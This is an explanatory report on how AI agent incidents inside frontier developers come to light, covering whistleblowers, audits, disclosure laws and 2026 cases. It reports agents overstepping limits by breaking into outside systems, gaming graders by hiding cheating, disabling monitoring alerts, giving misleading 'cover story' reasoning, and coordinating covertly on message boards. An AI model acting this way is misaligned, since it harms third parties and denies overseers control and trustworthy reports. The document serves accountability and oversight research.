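# How dangerous AI behaviour inside companies becomes known: whistleblowers and independent verification access

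## What outsiders cannot see inside an AI company

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newer models often work as agents. An agent uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending requests to other computers, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An incident occurs when an agent acts outside what its developer intended or authorised and this causes, or could have caused, harm.

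An incident can occur long before a model reaches the public. Developers train and test their models in private, their staff often use a model in their own work before customers can, and some models never go on sale. Regulators, customers and the owners of other computer systems therefore learn of dangerous behaviour only when somebody tells them, the damage reaches them, or the developer gives an outsider access. The most important sources are whistleblowers, who report from the inside, and outside evaluators, who examine a developer's models or practices without working for it. How far the public can rely on either depends a good deal on which records exist and who may read them.

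### From training to release

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. In the later part, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The model may already be using tools at this stage, so it can cause an incident during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists the records a developer could show an auditor. For training, these include logs of each run, accounts of how computing power was allocated, and summaries of the training data.

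The researchers who run the training read such records, as does whoever receives the alerts if the developer has set up monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, and had not applied it to every training run with tools. It has since introduced a system in which only its own software and staff review the activity. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm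 is false.

The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different points in training. Investigators can use a series of checkpoints to see how a model's abilities and behaviour changed over time, as Brundage and colleagues note. Customers normally see only the version the developer chooses to release.

Testing produces a different kind of record. In an evaluation run, a model works on a set task in a controlled environment while a log captures its actions (Fortune, 2026). The log is a transcript, which AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines as containing the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Transcripts are probably the most informative records a developer holds about an agent's behaviour, and there are a great many of them. The developer's own staff can read them, and for some tests, so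 can the contractors who build the test environments. The public usually gets a system card, a report in which the developer describes the model and summarises its own test results.

Outsiders also cannot see internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release or without any release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that customers can use but that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data for the next model. The wider definition seems better for thinking about incidents, since releasing an agent to customers does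 not make its access to the company's training systems any safer.

AI companies' internal models can differ considerably from their public products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions built to comply with any request. These models can also have permissions that no customer gets, to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs. Their use leaves system logs and monitoring alerts, as well as human records, which Brundage and colleagues list as approval emails, request tickets, escalation threads, internal incident reports and board minutes. Outsiders mostly do not know who inside the company can read which of these records. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose even the basic facts: roughly how many employees can use an internal model, how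 long it runs without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Internal use can also reveal behaviour that testing missed. Outsiders know of one case because OpenAI chose to publish it in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways during limited use by staff, and that its tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

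Release gives outsiders more information about a model than any earlier stage does. Customers complain, researchers run experiments, reporters write about failures and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so information gets out only when the company decides to share it. An investigator reconstructing an incident would also want material from before release. The Decoder reported that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said it would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

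### What a test of the released model can miss

A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty. Anthropic had given its Claude models hacking exercises that involved finding a piece of hidden information on a simulated network. Some of the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and in six runs the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. The company began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Its review covered 141,006 runs. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and the company had not yet managed to reach the third.

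A careful outsider who tested the Claude models on sale that spring could have honestly reported nothing wrong. One of the three models involved was an internal research model, which the outsider could not have tested. The other two ran in the exercises without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for general release, and Anthropic maintains that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The outsider would also have lacked the faulty test environment. The evidence was in transcripts that nobody had searched for it.

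The claim about the safeguards comes from Anthropic, which was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published the claim. But the example does not depend on that claim. A released model can differ from the model in an incident in its parameters, safeguards, permissions and task, and any one of these differences may be enough to hide the behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues consider tests of public products valuable but insufficient, and they expect the gap between what insiders and outsiders can see to widen. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, or publish less about them to avoid helping criminals. More capable models may also perform below their real ability when tested. This would affect tests inside the company too, but staff can at least compare the results with what the model did elsewhere.

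### How an incident becomes known

Outsiders can learn of an incident in seven main ways:

- The company publishes a statement, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in July 2026. The company then chooses the timing and the level of detail.
- The company files a report that the law requires. Kwon and Casper give the deadlines as 15 days under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Both laws also call for quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but neither includes a mechanism for independent verification.
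- The victim notices. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's own computers, which the developer does not control, although the victim may not be able to tell that an AI agent was responsible.
- An employee reports it. Employees are often the first people in a position to see a danger and potentially the only ones, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, part of a 2025 campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders.
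- An outside evaluator finds or examines it. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned the Hugging Face incident.
- A journalist uncovers it, usually with help from one of the other sources. Much reporting starts from what a company has already announced: Fortune covered Anthropic's three incidents the day after the company's post.
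- A court case brings it out. In American civil litigation each side can demand relevant documents and sworn testimony from the other, so internal messages may surface, often years later.

Most of these routes depend on someone at the company noticing the incident. Anthropic could not have reported in May what it discovered in July, whatever the legal deadline, and neither could an employee who never saw the transcripts. A victim, or an evaluator with access to the raw logs, could report an incident that the company had not noticed.

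### Whistleblowers, leakers and people who resign

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. An engineer who takes a concern past her manager to the board is a whistleblower even if no outsider hears about it. AIWI expects employees to raise most AI risks internally before reporting them elsewhere.

A leaker passes confidential information to people the company has not authorised to have it. The information need not concern any danger, and the recipient need not be able to act on it. Someone who resigns in protest gives up a job to express disagreement and may disclose no facts.

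An engineer who finds a transcript in which an agent entered another company's systems is a whistleblower if she sends it to a state regulator. If she posts the launch date of the next model on an anonymous forum, she is a leaker. If she quits and writes that she has lost confidence in the leadership, she has resigned in protest, but her readers don't learn about the transcript. One person can do all three, and the press often uses the terms loosely.

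The law protects only certain disclosures. A protected disclosure is a report for which the employer may not lawfully punish the person who made it. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion and lawsuits. Whether a report is protected depends on what it concerns and who receives it, so an employee who takes a serious and truthful warning to the wrong recipient may have no protection.

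### Evaluating a model and auditing a company

Outside examiners can evaluate a model, measuring what it can do or tends to do. They can also audit its developer, checking the developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard using information that is not public. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses models or the organisations behind them. They use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. The audits they propose involve both evaluation and verification.

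An evaluation might find that a model breaks into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts. An auditor would ask whether the company ran that test before giving its staff the model, as its safety policy promised, who read the result, and whether anyone who objected got an answer. Besides the model and computing power that an evaluator needs, the auditor also needs access to emails, minutes and staff. A company can do well in an evaluation and badly in an audit, for example if its model passes every test but nobody reads the alerts.

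METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff use them. The companies granted this access voluntarily, and it went well beyond what outsiders get by testing a released product.

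### Three positions

People take three positions on how to give outsiders a better view, and many hold more than one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, recommended both whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues treat whistleblowing as a complement to audits.

One position is that laws and company policies should make it safe for employees to report danger, because they are closest to it. Another is that developers should invite independent experts in to evaluate, on terms the two sides negotiate, and let them publish what they find. The third is that the law should require access, so that a developer could not refuse outside examination. Kwon and Casper compare this to American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring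 data.

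## How dangerous behaviour has come to light so far

No named employee seems to have broken the news of any of the incidents that became public in 2026, although AIWI argues that employees are often the first to see a danger. The news came from victims, outside researchers, journalists and the companies themselves. Insiders mostly spoke later, telling reporters anonymously what the companies had left out.

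### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts of it, as have METR's outside investigators. The attack lasted three days in July, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

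- 8 to 13 May: An agent in a training run, set a task that it could not do without the internet, tried to get round the block and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in an internal software store, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet. Around the same time one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed forbidden internet access.
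- 27 June: A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- 4 to 7 July: Heavy use by the agents crashed the software store. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control over it, took it offline and brought up a repaired version. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.
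- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: Over a weekend and the following Monday, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: The victim told the public. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but it did not yet know which model they ran on.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
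- 19 July: A new alert pointed to unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. About five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the evaluation.
- 20 July: OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.
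- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The public learned of the attack five days after it began, and of OpenAI's part in it ten days after it began. This was fast compared with the other cases of 2026, mainly because the victim, Hugging Face, was good at detecting intrusions. Its own AI tools flagged the compromise, and it then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Anthropic's case suggests that most victims could not do this.

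OpenAI (2026) wrote in its statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and the technical report shows that nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day. OpenAI would probably have called Hugging Face anyway once it found the stolen credentials. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would also have told the public if Hugging Face had not already done so.

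Employees could have reported the message board during the 56 days between 26 May, when a team saw it in use, and OpenAI's announcement. As far as is publicly known, nobody on that team and none of the responders in June and July took the matter outside the company. They may not have recognised it as dangerous. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the communication between agents. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

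Insiders gave the public an important part of the story a month before OpenAI did, although they did not reveal the attack itself. Three days after the company's announcement, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai gave the first public account of the delay in a Reuters report, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. These people said that OpenAI had not realised its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's post, and that agents had earlier left notes on how to escape the company's restrictions. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. The technical report a month later broadly confirmed the sequence and the messages between agents.

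### The other incidents

A case in Germany became known without any company disclosing it. In early September, Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* described more than 15,000 edits that AI agents had made to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The activity began in May. The agents used the site as a message board to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and hide their behaviour. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

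Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they inferred the connection to the company from user names that suggested OpenAI, server logs that pointed to cloud computers it sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees' repeated visits to the site afterwards. OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. But its spokesperson also explained why the German activity would not have belonged in the Hugging Face report, which suggests that the company accepted the link.

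Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks. Four described a dispute inside the company in which some investigators wanted to look more widely at such activity and others, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Neither the website's moderator nor the outside researchers could have known about any such dispute. If the four people are right, the dispute matters more than many of the technical details, because it bears on whether the company would have found and disclosed other cases.

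The Australian case shows how long disclosure can take when the victim notices nothing. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages, which a minister later tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of past runs. The company took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident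 nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That was 97 days after it happened. He complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributes the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The company surely needed to do some checking, since it was reviewing a very large number of runs. But Hugging Face published its first account within days, while its investigation was still incomplete, and stated what it did not yet know.

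Less detail is available on the remaining cases. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed incidents from the summer in which its agents probed US government websites. Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions by its Claude models on 30 July. Meta has also reported that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Google confirmed an incident involving its Gemini model after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

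The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the British government's AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The targets were all simulated, so the tests showed what the model might do but were not an incident in the sense used here.

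| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents and the German-language website | From May | 4 September | Three to four months | Outside researchers, through the press |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | 97 days | The Australian government, which OpenAI had told |
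| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents and US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Meta's systems | Unclear | By 16 November | Unclear | Meta |
| Google's Gemini | Unclear | 2026 | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal; Google then confirmed it |
| AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra (simulated) | Before the model's release | 28 September | Unclear | AISI |

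Excluding simulated tests, the table has seven entries. The company made the behaviour public first in three, the victim or its government in two, outside researchers in one and a newspaper in one. None was first made public by a named whistleblower or by an evaluator to whom a company had given access.

Companies lead this count, but it probably makes them look better than they should. None of the dated cases became public before 16 July, although three had begun in April, May and June. Hugging Face's post came first, then OpenAI's announcement, which led Anthropic to begin its own search. The attack probably also prompted the wide review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. One alert victim may therefore account, directly or indirectly, for three of the seven entries.

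*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, uses several of these incidents to argue that a company left to regulate itself will share only what it wants to. The three help whistleblowers, so they have a position to defend, but their reading fits the Hugging Face and German cases well. It fits the Medicare case less well, because OpenAI's own review found the intrusion and OpenAI told the victim, though slowly and through the wrong mailbox. The three would have every reason to point to a whistleblower who exposed one of these attacks, but even they credit Hugging Face and outside investigators.

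### The "whistleblower" of 31 July

On 31 July, the Indian outlet Outlook Business reported that a whistleblower had alleged that an OpenAI model had behaved in ways its researchers had not foreseen during a cybersecurity test. The model had reportedly escaped parts of its test environment, exploited security weaknesses and communicated with outside systems. The article opened by warning that "human extinction is a possibility".

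The article does not name the whistleblower, give their job or say whether they ever worked at OpenAI. It cites no documents and takes its account from Business Today, another Indian outlet.

The factual claims were also old. OpenAI had published all of them ten days earlier, in more detail and with the victim's name, which Outlook Business leaves out. The article describes the episode as taking place inside a controlled test, although it was already public knowledge that the agents had broken into another company. The warning about extinction is an opinion that many people in the field had already expressed. This report should not count as a disclosure unless the person turns out to have supplied something that the press did not print. The press sometimes uses the word "whistleblower" for anyone who raises an alarm.

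### Why required reporting did not catch the attack

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

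- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic risk" for certain dangers, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
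- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three provisions plainly do not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents injured nobody and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. The legislators were apparently thinking of disasters, but the incidents of 2026 have so far been intrusions. An AI system can break into another company's live servers and take its private code without triggering any of the three.

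The fourth kind comes closer. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, but the exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. The more natural reading seems to be that breaking out of the test was not its purpose, though a company lawyer could argue that a test which invites hacking also invites attempts to get around its own controls.

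Even on that reading, someone would have to show deception against the developer. OpenAI reports that the models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader, but that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also reports little evidence that the models tried to mislead human reviewers. The statute does not settle whether an automated grader is part of "the developer". The company is also the first to judge whether its own case meets the final condition, materially increased catastrophic risk.

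The deadline would not have helped the public much either. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a report due within fifteen days could have come as late as 4 August, two weeks after the company's own announcement. If the fifteen days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But the staff on call had not thought the June activity serious enough to stop the evaluation, so they would probably not have reported it to the state as a critical incident.

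SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Outsiders therefore have no routine way to find out whether OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face, or whether any company filed one about anything else in the table.

A later case might test the fourth definition better. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary internal use, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the questions of deception and catastrophic risk would remain.

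### California's lawsuit and the 80 incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which under California law includes misleading the public. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants the court to order changes in the company's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

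California claims that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on these allegations and that the 80 cases are ones the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The figure doesn't necessarily mean 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because "lost control" could cover an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into a government portal.

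OpenAI has so far responded through a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, and not in a court filing. He told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He does not dispute the figure of 80 in the statements that the two outlets quote. The company may well dispute it in court, or may argue that it reflects how thoroughly its staff searched. A developer that reviews its old runs carefully will report more incidents than one that never looks, so one cannot conclude from the number that OpenAI is more dangerous than its competitors.

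The figure gives a rough idea of how incomplete the table is. Four of the seven entries concern OpenAI, and ITPro reports that OpenAI had revealed six further instances of misaligned behaviour the week before the Medicare news. If all ten belong among the 80, the public had learned of about an eighth of the total from these disclosures. The real share could be higher, since some entries probably cover several of the 80 incidents, but they would have to cover a great many to account for them all.

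The number also came out by a route not in the table. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and the public learned the figure when the state sued. The state had legal powers that Hugging Face, the researchers in Germany and the reporters lacked. Even so, it accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, so 80 may not be the final count.

### What the tally cannot show

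The table may undercount whistleblowers because some insiders stay anonymous. It credits the German case to outside researchers because they found and published the evidence, but Reuters also had sources who knew of the case from inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's report on Gemini may have relied on insiders too, and if so, an employee was the first to disclose that case. Whistleblowers may also be behind some company statements. An engineer who persuades her managers to publish counts as a whistleblower here, but the public would see only the company's announcement. The public can therefore identify no whistleblowers in these cases, though there may have been several.

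Whistleblowers might also be absent for reasons that have little to do with what employees know. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the discouragement would partly explain a low number of whistleblowers.

The larger problem is that the table, as a tally of publicly known break-ins, will mostly miss incidents that stay inside a company's own network. In every case with a known target, the agents touched computers outside the company that built or tested them. This left traces that a victim or a researcher could find, and there was someone the developer had to notify. Agents that disable monitoring inside their own developer's network leave no outside victim, and neither did the May message board as long as it stayed on OpenAI's servers. The possible sources for such incidents are the company, its employees and any evaluator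 or regulator with access to its records. A whistleblower would matter most in these cases.

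## The case for protecting and encouraging insiders

Because some incidents leave no outside victim to complain, a number of former AI researchers, lawyers and campaigners want governments and companies to encourage employees to speak up and make it safe to do so.

The best-known statement of this view is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. It followed a dispute over OpenAI's practice of pressing departing staff to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported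 on the agreements.

The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and to take no earned equity away from people who voice it
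- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- to refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

### Why employees

Employees often see a danger first. Bullock and Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks.

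Employees also understand the context. An outsider looking through OpenAI's software store in May 2026 might have seen only some misplaced files. An employee would have known that the agents were not supposed to leave each other notes or use the internet, and could have asked a colleague whether this had happened before.

Finally, employees already have whatever access their jobs require, while outside evaluators have to negotiate theirs. Koch, Turner and Scorah mention a complaint that OpenAI refused to answer when members of Congress asked about other incidents. If legislators cannot get an answer from the company, an employee who knows it becomes very valuable.

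Protecting whistleblowers also places little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold point out that it doesn't delay products or prescribe safety procedures, because a company complies simply by not punishing whistleblowers. They note that even commentators who dislike most AI regulation, such as Dean Ball and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to bills of this kind.

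Advocates' best evidence comes from finance. Since 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers. Insiders evidently supply useful information even to a regulator with strong powers of its own. But the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers offers no rewards, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. The SEC's record is therefore better evidence for protection combined with rewards than for protection alone.

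Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* adds the argument that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. On this view, an employee who objects loudly can change what a company does before any legislature has time to act, even if she reveals nothing new.

### The routes insiders use

An employee who wants to raise a concern has roughly eight options, and many people try more than one:

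- **A manager or internal hotline.** This is usually the fastest route to someone who can stop a dangerous training run.
- **The board.** Directors can overrule the executives, so this route makes sense when the executives are the problem.
- **A regulator.** The choices include the SEC, a state attorney general and the EU's AI Office. The law firm Debevoise advises companies to prepare for more of these reports. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes regulators as still interested in AI, although the SEC and the Justice Department are bringing fewer cases and paying lower awards.
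- **A legislator.** In October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models in place until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January they will control the committees that issue subpoenas.
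- **A lawyer or support group.** AIWI refers insiders to lawyers, often unpaid ones, and offers grants for legal defence. It also runs a service called Third Opinion, through which an employee can anonymously ask independent experts whether a worry is justified, without revealing confidential information.
- **The press.** AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It considers these concerns, if anything, more specific about the companies' operations than those of the six named whistleblowers it had studied.
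- **An open letter.** Signing with others spreads the risk, but a text that many people can sign tends to be general.
- **A public resignation.** This attracts attention and shows that the person means it, but it also ends their access.

Open letters and resignations usually express opinions. "A Right to Warn" revealed no incident, but AIWI counts Kokotajlo's part in it as one of only two cases, among those it studied, that significantly influenced new legislation, in his case SB 53.

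Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. He gave up money to leave, so it is hard to doubt that he believes this. But his warning was also an opinion, a forecast about AI in general. He is not known to have disclosed a new incident with it, and a regulator could not have learned from it which model to examine.

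*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, is harder to classify. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills writes that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to stop training new ones, and others are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

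Most of this is opinion, but the sources also made factual claims. They told Mills that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. The Axios report gives no model, date or test for these claims, so an outsider cannot tell whether they describe something new or some of the 80 or so cases in California's lawsuit.

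The sources may have been vague because details would have identified them. They also had a legal reason to be careful, since American whistleblower law gives very little protection to employees who talk to reporters.

### Danger that breaks no law

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. This works well for fraud or unpaid wages but badly for a new technology, because legislators have not yet prohibited many of the things that could go wrong.

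Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety test shows that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a crime in this. But until then nobody could be sure that the company had broken any law, so an employee who reported the results to the government might have no remedy if the company fired her. Bullock and Arnold compare this legal uncertainty to that around the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999, when it was unclear whether its business was legal. American courts didn't settle the question for its successors until 2005.

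OpenAI's message board is a real example. The company was not clearly breaking any law when one of its teams noticed the board in May. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, an employee could have cited computer intrusion laws, though a lawyer might have asked who had the criminal intent those laws usually require. A statute that covers only lawbreaking might therefore not have protected a warning until it was too late to prevent the attack.

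The objection to protecting reports of danger is that "danger" is much vaguer than "illegal". Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* grants that executives have reason to fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold share some of this concern, and favour protecting reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, made inside the company or to suitable officials. Federal employees already have similar protection, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. This compromise would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harms, such as Coxon's.

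### What the laws cover

The table compares California's general statute with three laws or proposals that go further. The EU column combines the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 and the AI Act. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

| | California's general statute | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | No, still a bill | Yes, through national laws |
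| Who has protection | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who help them |
| What they may report | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law related to AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let others steal AI technology | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law, including conduct that defeats the law's purpose |
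| To whom | Government agencies, or people in the company with power to act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power to act | The US attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people in the company with power to act | The company, national authorities, EU bodies and, under some conditions, the public |
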